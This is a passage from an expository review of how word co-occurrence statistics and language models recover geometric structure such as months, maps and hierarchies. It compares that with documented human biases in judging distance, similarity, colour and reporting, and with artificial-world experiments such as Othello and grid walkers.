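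Using only the order of the distances also removes a kind of bias that averaging cannot. Suppose everyone compresses long distances in the same way, so that a tenfold difference comes out as a sixfold one. The mean estimate stays wrong however many people contribute, but the order of the distances is still correct. *Some Theory for Ordinal Embedding* (Arias-Castro, 2015) allows the reported dissimilarities to be any increasing function of the true distances, even an unknown one. The method fails if the bias changes the order, for instance if people misplace one particular city.

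### Why the months form a circle

Most text doesn't state comparisons either, but it contains *co-occurrence statistics*, which measure how often words appear near one another. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) derives the geometry that a model can recover from these statistics. It starts with static word embeddings from simple models such as word2vec, which learn from co-occurrence alone.

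Let $P_i$ be the frequency of word $i$ and $P_{ij}$ the frequency with which words $i$ and $j$ occur close together. If the words were unrelated, $P_{ij}$ would equal $P_iP_j$. The models approximately learn the table

$$M_{ij}=\frac{P_{ij}-P_iP_j}{\tfrac12(P_{ij}+P_iP_j)}\approx\log\frac{P_{ij}}{P_iP_j}.$$

If two words occur together three times as often as chance predicts, $M_{ij}$ is 1. If they avoid each other, it is negative. Training looks for vectors such that the product $w_i\cdot w_j$ is as close as possible to $M_{ij}$ for every pair of words. Since the vectors have fewer coordinates than there are words, they can't reproduce the whole table. They keep its strongest patterns, which are the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues. (An eigenvector is a list of numbers that multiplication by the table only rescales, and the eigenvalue is the factor.)

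Karkada and colleagues then assume that how often two months co-occur depends only on the time between them, apart from how common each month's name is. March and April would co-occur as readily as September and October. They call this *translation symmetry*. In general, for words with positions $x_i$ in time or space, it says that

$$P_{ij}=P_iP_j\,\tilde C(\operatorname{dist}(x_i,x_j)),$$

where $\tilde C$ is some function of distance.

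With this symmetry, each row of the months' table is the row above it shifted by one place. Multiplying a sine or cosine wave by such a table gives the same wave with a different height, so the eigenvectors are waves. The vector for month $m$ is therefore proportional to

$$\left[a_1\cos\tfrac{2\pi m}{12},\;a_1\sin\tfrac{2\pi m}{12},\;a_2\cos\tfrac{4\pi m}{12},\;a_2\sin\tfrac{4\pi m}{12},\;\dots\right].$$

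The first two coordinates complete one cycle a year, the next two complete two cycles, and so on. In English Wikipedia, co-occurrence between months falls off roughly exponentially with the time between them, so the slowest waves have the largest amplitudes $a_n$. A model that keeps only two coordinates for the months therefore places them on a circle.

We can measure what the circle preserves. The table gives straight-line distances between months on a circle with a radius of 1.

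| Months apart | Distance | Relative to neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.52 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.9 |
| 3 | 1.41 | 2.7 |
| 4 | 1.73 | 3.3 |
| 5 | 1.93 | 3.7 |
| 6 | 2.00 | 3.9 |

Every comparison is correct, so the rank correlation with the calendar is 1. But opposite months, which are six times as far apart in the year as neighbours, are only 3.9 times as far apart on the circle. The ordinary correlation across all 66 pairs is still 0.97, which makes this compression easy to miss. No information is lost, because anyone who knows that the months lie on a circle can recover the ratio of 6 by measuring along its edge.

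Keeping more waves reduces the ratio further. If the vectors have enough coordinates to reproduce the table exactly, the squared distance between two words is $2(C(0)-C(d))$, where $C(d)$ is the table's entry for words a distance $d$ apart. With an exactly exponential fall-off, the ratio for the months is at most 1.8. The order of the distances still survives, because the distance between vectors grows whenever co-occurrence falls. If there are many items, nonmetric scaling can recover the layout from that order alone, knowing only that the fall-off is a decreasing function.

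Years don't wrap around as months do, so their vectors form an open curve. Karkada and colleagues predicted its shape and found it in Wikipedia embeddings for the years 1700 to 2020. They had no exact formula for American states, which are unevenly spaced, so they computed the waves numerically for the 48 contiguous states. The strongest patterns in the real embeddings vary slowly across the map, roughly as predicted.

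The same theory explains why a linear probe can read off a date or a latitude. A position is a straight ramp, and a sum of waves can approximate a ramp. If the probe uses the $r$ strongest components, Karkada and colleagues prove that the share of variation it misses is at most

$$\frac{6}{\pi^2}\left(\left(\frac{r}{V_D}\right)^{1/D}-\frac{\sqrt D}{2}\right)^{-1},$$

where $D$ is 1 for time and 2 for a map, and $V_D$ is 2 or $\pi$ respectively. The bound assumes many evenly spaced items on a continuum that wraps around. For time, 21 components are enough to bring the missing share down to 6 per cent, and 41 bring it to 3 per cent. A map needs about 360 components for 6 per cent, because the waves have two directions to cover.

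The bound describes the best possible probe, not one fitted to a few examples. Karkada and colleagues fitted probes to 60 of the years from 1900 to 2020 and tested them on the rest. The error on the fitted years fell as predicted and nearly vanished when the number of components reached 60, but at that point the error on the other years spiked. The usual penalty on large weights removed the spike.

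### Deleting every link between the months

The circle can survive without evidence from sentences that mention two months together. Karkada and colleagues replaced every co-occurrence count between months with the value expected by chance, so the table no longer contained any direct evidence that March is closer to April than to September. They then computed vectors with 1,000 coordinates for a vocabulary of 25,000 words. The months still formed a circle in the right order, and the products of their vectors closely matched the deleted counts. They left "May" out of the fit because it is also a verb.

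The missing structure came from other words. "Ski" occurs more often near "December" than near "August", and "beach" shows the opposite pattern. Karkada and colleagues describe this with a *latent variable*, an unobserved quantity that influences many observed ones. Here it is the time of year $t$. Each seasonal word has a peak time $t_i$, and its frequency varies around its average $P(i)$:

$$P(i\mid t)=P(i)\,\big(1+g(t-t_i)\big).$$

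The function $g$ is highest at zero and averages zero over the year. If two words depend on each other only through the season, averaging over the year gives

$$P(i,j)=P(i)P(j)\,\big(1+K(t_i-t_j)\big),$$

where $K$ measures how much the two seasonal patterns overlap. Co-occurrence then depends only on the difference between the peak times, so the symmetry that Karkada and colleagues had to assume for the months follows from the latent variable.

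A small calculation shows why deleting the co-occurrences between months hardly moves their vectors. Suppose each seasonal word is 50 per cent more common than average at its peak and 50 per cent less common half a year later. Two words with the same peak then co-occur 12.5 per cent more often than chance. If 1,000 seasonal words have peaks spread evenly over the year, the once-a-year wave has an eigenvalue of about 62. Deleting the 144 entries for pairs of months changes that eigenvalue by at most about 0.75. Adding more seasonal words raises the eigenvalue without increasing the effect of the deletion.

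The circle's survival depends on compression. If the vectors had as many coordinates as the vocabulary has words, they could reproduce the altered table exactly, including the blanks, and the circle would disappear. With 1,000 coordinates, the model keeps the patterns that thousands of entries support but not the blanks, which don't fit those patterns.

Karkada and colleagues also tried to rebuild the circle from the months and a few helper words. Ten strongly seasonal words were enough to restore the order of the months. The words "one" to "seventeen" did not help, since numbers have no season. With helpers drawn from the 100 most seasonal words, the error fell in proportion to $1/\sqrt H$, where $H$ is the number of helpers. Averaging independent estimates reduces error at the same rate, so this result makes sense if each helper provides a separate, noisy estimate of when a month falls.

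Helper words can share a bias too. Most English text comes from the northern hemisphere, where December is cold. Adding more of it strengthens the link between "December" and "ski" but doesn't show that December is a summer month in Sydney. The circle of months would survive this bias because the months come in the same order in both hemispheres, but the relation between months and weather would be right only for the northern hemisphere.

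### Attributes and hierarchies

The same argument works for structures other than time and space. In *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings*, Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues (2025) studied why the vector for "king", minus "man", plus "woman", lands near "queen". They describe each word by yes-or-no attributes, such as royal or female, and assume that each attribute affects co-occurrence independently. The ratio $P_{ij}/P_iP_j$ is then a product with one factor per attribute, so its logarithm is a sum with one term per attribute.

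This gives each attribute its own coordinate. If we write +1 for yes and −1 for no, then "king" is (+1, −1) on royal and female, "man" is (−1, −1), "woman" is (−1, +1) and "queen" is (+1, +1). King minus man plus woman gives (+1, +1), which is "queen". The real coordinates are stretched by different amounts for different attributes, but the sum still gives "queen".

Noise in the counts matters less as the vocabulary grows. With $d$ attributes there are $2^d$ possible words. The gaps between the important eigenvalues grow roughly as $2^d/d$, while independent noise of size $\sigma$ in each entry can shift the eigenvalues by only about $2\sigma\sqrt{2^d}$. For $\sigma=1$, the gaps are about 340 and the shift about 128 with 12 attributes, compared with about 4,100 and 512 with 16. In a simulation with 12 attributes, Korchinski and colleagues found that the analogies still came out almost perfectly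 after they kept only 15 per cent of the possible words, which left less than 3 per cent of the table, and added noise to what remained.

They repeated the deletion test on Wikipedia. For each family of analogies, they erased the co-occurrences between the paired words that define it, such as "king" and "queen". Accuracy hardly dropped, so here too the relation between two words is recorded mostly in how each co-occurs with the rest of the vocabulary.

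Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, extend the theory to categories. WordNet, a database of English words, records relations such as "an owl is a bird" and "a bird is an animal" as a tree. Nava and Wyart found that words co-occur less the more steps separate them in this tree. They prove that if this holds exactly for a regular tree in which every category splits in two, the strongest patterns separate broad categories and weaker ones separate narrower categories. In a small tree of organisms, one pattern separates plants from animals, and weaker ones separate birds from fish and flowers from trees. Many trees sampled from WordNet showed the predicted structure far more clearly than the same trees with shuffled labels.

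This ordering affects what a compressed model loses. Broad distinctions have larger eigenvalues, so they survive when the model has few coordinates or noisy counts, while finer ones, such as the difference between a daisy and a poppy, may disappear. In the waves for time and space, coarse position likewise outlasts fine position.

### The world or people's picture of it

If a model combines millions of human descriptions, its states may match what people collectively believe about the world better than they match the world itself. Taniguchi, Ueda and colleagues (2025) use this idea in *Generative Emergent Communication* to explain how language models know anything about the world. Under their *collective world model hypothesis*, each person builds an internal model by seeing and acting, language gradually comes to encode what these models have in common, and a language model reconstructs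 that common structure from text.

Taniguchi and colleagues' formal example is a naming game. Two agents look at the same object, and one proposes a name. The other accepts it with a probability that depends on how well the name fits its own internal representation, and then they swap roles. Earlier work proved that this game carries out the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, a standard method of statistical inference. The agents can therefore settle on names that reflect both their observations, even though neither has access to the other's internal representation. Combining different people's partial views in this way can do more than average them, because the views can complement one another. Taniguchi and colleagues say it is an open question whether real conversation works this way.

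Under this hypothesis, pooling the agents' observations corrects errors that differ between them, but if all of them have the same faulty eyes or mistaken assumptions, they will agree on the same wrong answer. In the averaging example, more text would bring a model closer to the collective estimate, but even a perfect match would be 20 km off the true distance.

This can be tested on the documented biases in how people judge distances and directions. If models inherit a collective picture, their errors should resemble the human ones. If their errors are smaller or different, they must be learning from something in text besides human impressions. That is plausible, because text also contains coordinates, timetables and survey results, which come from instruments and don't share the biases of memory. Suppose a tenth of the estimates in the averaging example came from an atlas and had no bias.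 A plain average would still be off by 18 km, but a model that learned to rely on the atlas could remove the bias almost entirely.

What people write also differs from what they believe. In the Wikipedia embeddings, the curve of years has kinks at the two world wars, which Karkada and colleagues attribute to the large number of articles about them. Writers don't believe that time ran differently in those years. The distortion comes from what they find worth describing, and because they largely agree on that, more articles of the same kind won't remove it.

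Taniguchi and colleagues also claim more than their argument supports. They hold that a model that predicts text well must develop an internal space whose relations mirror those in people's minds, because language is the only channel between the two. But a channel only limits how much information gets through. It doesn't determine the geometry at the other end, and even the idealised circle of months preserves distances only in distorted form. They acknowledge that direct evidence for the hypothesis is limited.

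### How far the proofs reach

The theorems about months, attributes and hierarchies apply to word embeddings, where we know which table the model approximates. Large language models also learn from word order, grammar and long passages, and no comparable theorem covers them. But Karkada and colleagues found similar shapes for months, years and states in Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google. Nava and Wyart found the hierarchical pattern in the vectors that a Gemma model uses to score possible next words. These matches suggest that co-occurrence still shapes larger models, but they don't show that it is the only cause.

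The larger models also have distortions of their own, including two in Gemma 2 2B that are unrelated to history or geography. The model reads years digit by digit, so its internal states for 1735, 1835 and 1935 are similar although the years are a century apart. Its strongest pattern for US states separates names with two pieces, such as New York and West Virginia, from the others.

Translation symmetry is an assumption about text. Karkada and colleagues checked it directly for words that name months and years, where it holds well on average, but their evidence for American states is more qualitative. The symmetry is less likely to hold where some places matter much more than others. Towns may co-occur with a distant capital more often than with each other, and a political border can make neighbours co-occur less often. Even where the symmetry holds, the theory predicts that a flat region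 will be recovered accurately at its centre but distorted at its edges.

The simplest version of the theory assumes that the table has no negative eigenvalues, but about half are negative for Wikipedia text. Karkada and colleagues show that the waves still appear under a weaker assumption. The formulas then correctly predict the waves' relative strengths but usually not their absolute size.

Words with several meanings, like the shared name Arlington, are a further difficulty. In the embeddings, "May" lies off the circle because it also appears in sentences where it expresses permission or possibility. Gemma 2 2B shows the same distortion when it is given the word alone. When the prompt makes clear that "May" is a month, the distortion fades from layer to layer and "May" moves back towards its place between April and June. The theory doesn't explain how the model corrects the distortion.

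## Studies of how much structure human descriptions keep

More text can bring a reader closer to the truth, but it can't correct errors that the writers share. Psychologists have measured many such errors by asking people to judge directions, similarities and colours, and computational linguists have compared what people write with what is true. The results depend on whether descriptions are compared with the physical world or with the world as people perceive and categorize it. For example, two lights made of different wavelengths can look identical. A writer who gives them the same colour name omits a physical difference but correctly reports how they look.

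### Errors in judged geography

Reno, Nevada, is further west than San Diego, but most people believe the opposite. In *Distortions in Judged Spatial Relations*, Stevens and Coupe (1978) propose that people store the spatial relation between two places only if both belong to the same larger unit, such as a state. On this account, people judge cities in different states by the relation between the states. California is generally west of Nevada, so they infer that San Diego is west of Reno.

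*Distortions in Cognitive Maps* (Tversky, 1992) describes a task in which participants saw a circle with north marked at the top and drew a line to show the direction from one city to another. Most wrongly put Portland, Maine, north of Portland, Oregon, apparently because Maine borders Canada and Oregon does not. Stevens and Coupe found the same kind of error with invented maps that participants had just learned, so it does not depend on American geography.

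Barbara Tversky's earlier experiments with the same task, reported in *Distortions in Memory for Maps* (1981), tested two further sources of error. People tend to line up neighbouring shapes, so they remember Europe as level with the United States, and South America as directly below North America. They also tend to turn tilted shapes upright. San Francisco Bay runs north-west to south-east, but people remember it as running north to south. The table gives her results for six pairs of cities, as percentages of participants. A line drawn due east or due north counted as neutral, since people who are guessing may prefer such lines.

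| Pair | True relation | Wrong as predicted | Neutral | Right or overcorrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philadelphia–Rome | Rome is further north | 78 | 12 | 10 |
| Seattle–Paris | Paris is further north | 54 | 26 | 20 |
| Washington–Madrid | Madrid is further north | 47 | 28 | 25 |
| New York–Santiago | New York is further west | 80 | 2 | 18 |
| Berkeley–Palo Alto | Berkeley is further west | 72 | 5 | 23 |
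| Oakland–San Jose | Oakland is further west | 71 | 9 | 20 |

These participants wrongly placed Rome south of Philadelphia by 78 to 10. People also made such errors when they recognised or arranged maps. When 215 people chose between a true world map and one with the continents more neatly lined up, 63 per cent preferred the false one. Of 60 people who placed a cut-out of South America in a frame, 75 per cent set it too upright. Participants still made the errors after being warned about them.

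Tversky chose pairs of places for which the comparison was close and the expected error would lead people to the wrong answer. Rome, for example, is only about two degrees of latitude north of Philadelphia. Her results show that people's errors in close comparisons don't cancel out. They don't show that people misplace Europe by thousands of kilometres. Stevens and Coupe's participants drew most directions reasonably well.

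People's estimates of distance also have systematic errors. In studies that Tversky's review describes, residents of Ann Arbor, Michigan, underestimated the distances between buildings that they grouped together, such as two campus buildings, relative to the distances between buildings in different groups. People who imagined themselves on the east coast exaggerated the distances between eastern cities relative to western ones, and people who imagined themselves on the west coast did the reverse. Errors that depend on viewpoint should partly cancel in a corpus with writers on both coasts.

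All these experiments tested memory, but a journalist can check an atlas. Published text should therefore contain fewer of these errors than descriptions from memory, though writers rarely check casual phrases such as "drove over to Reno".

### Similarity that no distance can fit

In *Features of Similarity* (1977), Amos Tversky found that judged similarity, unlike the distance between two points, depends on the direction of comparison. He gave 69 Israeli students 21 pairs of countries, each with one country more prominent than the other, and asked whether they preferred to say that the first was similar to the second or the reverse. For every pair, most students preferred the sentence that put the less prominent country first. For example, 66 chose "North Korea is similar to Red China" and only 3 chose the reverse.

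He then asked two groups of 77 students to rate the similarity of each pair on a 20-point scale, with the order of the countries reversed between the groups. On average, students rated the less prominent country as more similar to the prominent one than the other way round. The difference was statistically reliable, but that doesn't show how large it was. An experiment with letters gives a better idea of how large such effects can be. Participants saw two letters in quick succession, one of them a fixed standard, and judged whether they were the same. When one letter contained all the lines of the other, as E contains F, participants mistook the simpler letter for the more complex standard in 17.1 per cent of trials, and the more complex letter for the simpler standard in 12.4 per cent. A symmetric measure gives the same value in both directions, so it must miss at least one of these averages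 by 2.35 percentage points or more.

Tversky explains the asymmetry with a *contrast model*, which treats each item as a set of features. If $A$ and $B$ are the features of items $a$ and $b$, and $f$ measures how much a set of features matters, then

$$S(a,b)=\theta f(A\cap B)-\alpha f(A-B)-\beta f(B-A).$$

Shared features raise the similarity, and features that belong to only one item lower it. People concentrate on the item they are asked about, so the features only it has count for more, and $\alpha$ is larger than $\beta$. Suppose North Korea and China share six equally important features, and students can think of two more that only North Korea has and four that only China has. With $\theta=1$, $\alpha=0.5$ and $\beta=0.25$, North Korea's similarity to China is $6-1-1=4$, and China's similarity to North Korea is $6-2-0.5=3.5$.

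Similarity may also violate the triangle inequality. Tversky adapts an example from William James: Jamaica is similar to Cuba because they are close together, and Cuba was similar to Russia because of its politics, but Jamaica and Russia are hardly similar. Each comparison draws on different features, so the three judgments need not fit a single distance measure.

Text can keep the asymmetry, because writers choose which country to put first. It is lost when similarity is measured by the cosine between two word vectors, which is the same in both directions, so the loss comes from the choice of measure and not from the description. The asymmetry also may not be part of the world's structure at all. It depends on which country students find more prominent, so a text that keeps it records a fact about people. Tversky himself thinks symmetry is a useful approximation in many contexts.

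Written descriptions keep a good deal of perceived similarity. In another of his experiments, 48 people rated the similarity of all 66 pairs among 12 vehicles, and 40 others had 70 seconds per vehicle to list its features. The number of features two vehicles shared correlated with their rated similarity at 0.68, even though the lists were hasty and uneven, with 71 features for an airplane and 21 for a sled.

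### Colour words as compression

A colour vocabulary gives many different shades the same name. Suppose someone picks one of 330 coloured chips at random. Identifying the chip takes 8.4 bits, but a vocabulary of eleven words can convey at most 3.5 bits, so naming the chip loses at least 4.9 bits. A language could reduce the loss by adding colour words, but its speakers would then have more words to learn and use.

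Zaslavsky, Kemp and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Compression in Color Naming and Its Evolution*, tested whether languages strike this balance efficiently. They used the names that speakers of 110 languages, all from non-industrialised societies, had given to 330 chips, and added similar data for English. They treated the meaning that a speaker has in mind as a small cloud of colours centred on one chip, since people can't pin down a shade exactly. An efficient vocabulary then minimises

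$$I(M;W)-\beta I(W;U),$$

where $M$ is the intended meaning, $W$ the word and $U$ the colour. The first term measures complexity, the number of bits needed to choose a word for a meaning. The second measures accuracy, the number of bits the word gives a listener about the colour. If a language had one word for everything, both would be zero. A separate word for every chip would maximise both. The number $\beta$ sets how much accuracy is worth relative to complexity.

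Every language came close to the theoretical optimum, with a $\beta$ only slightly above 1. To check that this result was not too easy to get, Zaslavsky and colleagues made 39 variants of each language by shifting all its colour categories around the range of hues. An arbitrary set of categories should do about as well after a shift. But 93 per cent of the languages had a better trade-off than any of their variants, so the positions of the category boundaries matter.

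Zaslavsky and colleagues fitted parts of the model to the naming data. They chose a separate $\beta$ for each language and used the data to estimate how often people need to talk about each colour. To check these estimates, they derived them from some of the languages and tested the model on the others.

The efficiency is also relative to human vision. The chips' positions come from CIELAB, a three-dimensional colour space in which the distance between nearby colours reflects how different they look. Wavelengths of visible light lie on a line from violet to red, but people see violet and red as fairly similar, so hues form a circle. If text about colours yields a circle, it has preserved how similar the colours look to people but distorted the order of their wavelengths.

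Many speakers' names for a colour can convey more about it than one speaker's name, because people disagree about borderline shades. The model predicts such soft boundaries. If 70 per cent of speakers call one chip "green" and 30 per cent call it "blue", while 95 per cent call another chip "green", the first is probably closer to blue, even though most speakers call both chips "green".

### What goes without saying

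People rarely mention what everyone knows. Gordon and Van Durme (2013), in *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition*, called this *reporting bias* and showed that it can make word counts a badly misleading guide to how often events happen. In a large web corpus, "murdered" appeared roughly four times as often as "breathed".

Writers can make a rare colour look common by mentioning it more often than the usual one. Suppose that 950 of 1,000 bananas are yellow and 50 are green, and that writers mention the colour of 2 per cent of the yellow ones and 60 per cent of the green ones. They then describe 19 bananas as yellow and 30 as green. A reader who knew both rates could divide the counts by them to recover the 950 and the 50, but the counts alone aren't enough to work out the rates.

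In *The World of an Octopus*, Paik, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues (2021) collected people's judgments of the colours of 521 common objects and compared them with the colours that text associates with those objects. Language models' estimates were closer to the text's skewed colours than to people's judgments. Models that had also learned from images matched people's judgments better. This is good evidence that the errors came from the text and not only from the models.

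*Do Neural Language Models Overcome Reporting Bias?* (Shwartz and Choi, 2020) found that language models were better than word counts at judging common events plausible when text didn't mention them, but exaggerated how likely very rare events were. *Visual Commonsense in Pretrained Unimodal and Multimodal Models* (Zhang, Van Durme and colleagues, 2022) found that larger models were no better at estimating properties such as colour, and concluded that the data mattered more than model size. The models in both studies were far smaller than current ones. A much larger corpus is also likely to include children's books and encyclopedias that state the obvious, so these results don't settle whether scale can overcome reporting bias.

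### What newspapers keep

Newspapers keep enough geography for a rough map, though how far they fall short of what people know depends heavily on the measure. Louwerse and Zwaan asked 28 students in Memphis to mark the same 50 cities on a sheet of paper that showed only two axes. The students' average positions correlated with the real ones at 0.81 for longitude and 0.83 for latitude, while the positions estimated from newspapers correlated at only 0.29 to 0.61 for longitude and 0.32 to 0.44 for latitude. When the comparison took both coordinates together, however, the students scored 0.56, barely more than the 0.53 for the *Wall Street Journal*.

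The newspapers contained some of the structure that the earlier analysis had missed. Recchia and Louwerse (2014), in *Grounding the Ungrounded*, repeated the analysis with more articles and left out very short ones, which raised the average correlation for the three newspapers to 0.66. They chose the length cut-off that gave the highest correlation, so this figure may be slightly too high.

Recchia and Louwerse also tested how much it helps to know where other places are. They took 1,283 American places with known coordinates and counted how often each appeared within a few words of the 50 cities in a huge web corpus. To locate Memphis, for example, they found the places that co-occurred with it most often relative to chance, discarded any more than 600 miles from the central one, and averaged the coordinates of the rest. The estimates correlated with the true locations at 0.78 to 0.91, depending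 on how many neighbours they used. Louwerse and Zwaan's simpler count from the same corpus had reached only 0.32. Some of the improvement must come from the extra place names and from allowing for how common each name is, but the known coordinates also supply the scale and direction that co-occurrence lacks. Recchia and Louwerse had also made the task easier by dropping places that share a name with another sizeable place or with an ordinary word.

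*Reconstructing Maps from Text* reports an experiment in which traditional word-vector models could recover a map only if the city names occurred together. This seems to conflict with the result for the months, whose vectors still formed a circle after Karkada and colleagues removed every co-occurrence between them. The city names may have had too few other words in common to make up for not occurring together. The paper's second model, which stores individual passages instead of merging them into one vector per word, recovered maps regardless of how often the names occurred together. A model can therefore fail to recover a map even when the text contains the information needed.

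Newspaper text also carries information about the population of cities, because newspapers mention large cities more often. Louwerse and Zwaan found that the number of mentions correlated with population at 0.61 to 0.85. The students' population guesses correlated more strongly with the number of mentions (0.67 to 0.69) than with actual population (0.51). The number of mentions reflects fame as well as size. The *New York Times* sample mentions Las Vegas three times as often as Jacksonville, although the study's population table gives Las Vegas 258,000 people and Jacksonville 635,000. The students also thought Las Vegas was larger, with average guesses of 1.5 million for Las Vegas and 539,000 for Jacksonville. Students may overestimate the cities they read about, or students and journalists may both be drawn to famous places.

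There are similar signs for location. Gatti and colleagues showed 43 Italian students pairs of Italian cities and asked which was further north. The students' accuracy depended more on the real difference in latitude than on the difference in "linguistic latitude", which comes from word vectors. Their speed depended slightly more on the linguistic difference, and they answered faster when it was larger. This is weak support for the idea that text follows the mental map more closely than the real one, since the accuracy results suggest the opposite and each measure explained 7 per cent or less of the variation in speed.

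Text and memory both seem to preserve a place's region better than its position within that region. Barenholtz found that word vectors are fairly good at placing a town in the right country but poor at ordering towns within it. Stevens and Coupe's participants likewise relied on the state when they did not know a city's exact position. The causes may differ. In text, similar words surround the names of towns in one country because the towns share a language and a government.

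### Colours and animals without sight

People who have been blind from birth learn about colour largely from what others say. They can also touch, hear and move around, so they are not a pure test of language, but they cannot perceive through these other senses that grass is green. Their knowledge therefore shows which visual relations people can learn from conversation and reading.

Human descriptions preserve the relations among colours surprisingly well. Marmor (1978), in *Age at Onset of Blindness and the Development of the Semantics of Color Names*, asked students to judge how similar pairs of named colours were. The judgments of students who had been blind since early life produced roughly the same colour wheel as those of sighted students.

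Descriptions convey the colours of particular animals poorly. *Knowledge of Animal Appearance among Sighted and Blind Adults* (Kim, Elli and Bedny, 2019) compared 20 adults blind from birth with two sighted groups of 20 and 35. Participants ranked animals by size and height, and sorted them by shape, skin texture and colour. The blind and sighted groups agreed substantially, though imperfectly, on everything except colour.

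Remembered descriptions don't easily explain this, because sighted people found colour the easiest of the sorted properties to put into words. Kim, Elli and Bedny suggest that blind people infer an animal's appearance from what kind of animal it is and where it lives. The blind participants' mistakes fit this explanation. For instance, they tended to give bats the texture of mammals but the shape of birds. An animal's kind is a good guide to its shape and skin but a poor guide to its colour. Reporting bias may add to the difficulty with colour, because people may not bother to mention a colour even if it is easy to name.

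Kim, Aheimer and colleagues (2021) found in *Shared Understanding of Color among Sighted and Blind Adults* that blind adults were less likely than sighted ones to say that bananas are yellow or that stop signs are red. But both groups expected two bananas, or two stop signs, to match in colour more often than two cars, and they gave similar reasons. General principles about colour seem to survive description better than individual facts, perhaps because someone can infer a principle from many different remarks, but can learn that bananas are yellow only from remarks about bananas.

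### Which losses later learning could repair

These studies found four kinds of loss: omission, merging, random error and shared bias. A learner can repair an omission if other facts imply the missing one. Recchia and Louwerse could estimate where Memphis is from the places mentioned with it, because places mentioned together are usually close together. Similarly, a learner can infer an animal's shape from its kind, because animals of the same kind usually have similar shapes. Arbitrary facts, such as the colour of a particular species, have to come from a sentence that states them or from another source, such as photographs.

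Merging is reversible when something else in the text separates the merged items. Context can distinguish the two Portlands, and the proportions of speakers who say "green" and "blue" can distinguish two shades that share a name. Descriptions by eye cannot distinguish two lights that look identical, but text can still preserve the physical difference between them if it reports a spectrometer's readings.

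Random errors are the easiest to repair, since they largely cancel in an average such as the 28 students' map. Shared bias is the hardest to repair from descriptions of the same kind. If everyone moves Europe south relative to North America, the distances within each continent stay the same, so descriptions of either continent alone can't reveal the mistake. Correcting it requires text with different errors, such as a table of latitudes or the sunset times for Rome and Philadelphia. In reporting bias, people leave out the obvious, such as that a banana is yellow. These omissions become a shared bias when a learner assumes that yellow bananas are as rare as mentions of them, but a learner that discovers how rarely people state the obvious can correct for this.

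## Experiments with artificial worlds

A researcher who finds an error in a language model's geography can rarely tell whether the text or the training caused it, because nobody can list every remark about Memphis in a web corpus. Artificial worlds avoid this problem. The experimenter draws a street map or writes the rules of a game, writes a program that describes it in strings of symbols, and trains a model on those strings alone. The experimenter then knows both the world and how it was turned into text, and can measure how accurately the trained model represents that world.

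In most of these experiments, the descriptions leave out nothing important. A complete list of moves determines the position on a game board, so any error in the model's version of the board must come from training. In other experiments, the program is designed to make mistakes, which shows whether a model can become more accurate than its sources.

### Criteria for a learned world model

Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, propose criteria that researchers can test. Let $w$ be a state of the world, $\alpha(w)$ the text that describes it, and $f_1$ the part of the network that turns text into internal states. The states contain a world model if a simple function $g$, such as a linear probe, can extract some simplified description $\varphi(w)$ from them:

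$$g(f_1(\alpha(w)))=\varphi(w).$$

Here $\alpha$ maps the world to text and $f_1$ maps text to the model, so the equation means that a simple probe can read $\varphi(w)$ from the output of the composed map. In practice, the equation holds only approximately.

This is too easy to satisfy, so Li and colleagues add conditions. A world model is *learned* only if no equally simple function can extract $\varphi(w)$ from the text itself. It is *emergent* only if no equally simple function can extract $\varphi(w)$ from the network's output. It is *causal* if it determines some aspect of the output. Researchers test this by changing the internal state and observing the network's next output.

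Word counts already contain a rough map of the United States, so finding latitude in a language model's states does not show that the model learned it. One check is to run the same probe on a network with random weights, which has learned nothing. Li and colleagues suspect that general-purpose models contain at best local world models, which work for only some subjects.

### Othello

In the board game Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an 8-by-8 board, and each move flips the opponent's discs that it traps. A list of at most 60 squares records a whole game. In 2022 Li, Viégas, Wattenberg and three others trained a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, on such lists without showing it a board or giving it the rules.

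Probes could recover the board from the model's internal states, and changing this internal board changed the moves the model predicted, which shows that the model used it to make predictions. The model also did more than restate its input, because a disc's colour depends on every later move that turned it over. But the probes gave different results depending on whether the experimenters coded squares as black or white or by whose turn it was. Later work found that the model also relied on brittle rules of thumb, so Li and colleagues count the board as only part of the explanation for its predictions.

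### Does the geometry follow the world or the predictions?

A model might represent its world only as far as doing so helps it predict the next symbol. *Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers* (2026) tests this in a world small enough that one can calculate every probability. A walker starts at the centre of a square grid and takes 20 steps left, right, up or down. Each walk is picked at random from all those that end back at the centre, and small transformers learn to predict its first eight steps one by one.

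If the walker is at $(x,y)$ with $\tau$ steps left, its next step is to the left with probability

$$\tfrac14\Big(1+\frac{x+y}{\tau}\Big)\Big(1+\frac{x-y}{\tau}\Big).$$

When the walker is two squares to the right of the centre with 14 steps remaining, it goes left with probability 0.33 and right with probability 0.18. The probabilities for the next step therefore depend on the walker's position, but the position can't always be inferred from them. In a second version of the world, obstacles allow only up and down moves from the centre and from the squares two to its left and right. These three squares have the same probabilities for the next step, although the rest of the walk differs.

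The transformers represented the grid first and the predictions later. Just after the first attention step, which combines information from earlier symbols, the internal state was close to a linear function of three numbers, $x/t$, $y/t$ and $\log t$, where $t$ is the number of steps taken. These numbers explained 86 to 99 per cent of the variation in the state, and they differed among the three squares. Later layers turned this layout into probabilities for the next step. A model of the simple world and a model of the world with obstacles had a similarity score of 0.82 before that change and 0.43 after it, on a scale where 1 means the same geometry.

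Each move has its own direction vector, with left opposite to right and up opposite to down, and attention averages these vectors. After right, right and up, the average is $(2/3, 1/3)$. This average is the position divided by the number of steps $t$, so the map shrinks over time. For example, the square two to the right of the centre has $x/t=1$ after two steps and $x/t=1/3$ after six. At any given time the map is an exact scaled copy of the grid, and because the state also records the time, no information about position is lost.

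It is doubtful that this map counts as learned under the strict criterion, because the horizontal position is just the number of right moves minus the number of left moves, which a linear function can extract from the raw list. The result does show that good prediction doesn't require a particular internal geometry. The same study trained 60 recurrent networks, which read one symbol at a time and update a running state. They predicted equally well, and probes could recover the coordinates from them, but the coordinates were mixed with other information and did not form a separate stage. There are only 65,536 sequences of eight moves, and the final test covered the same sequences as the training, so the study does not measure how well any of these networks handle new ones.

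### A street map that does not fit together

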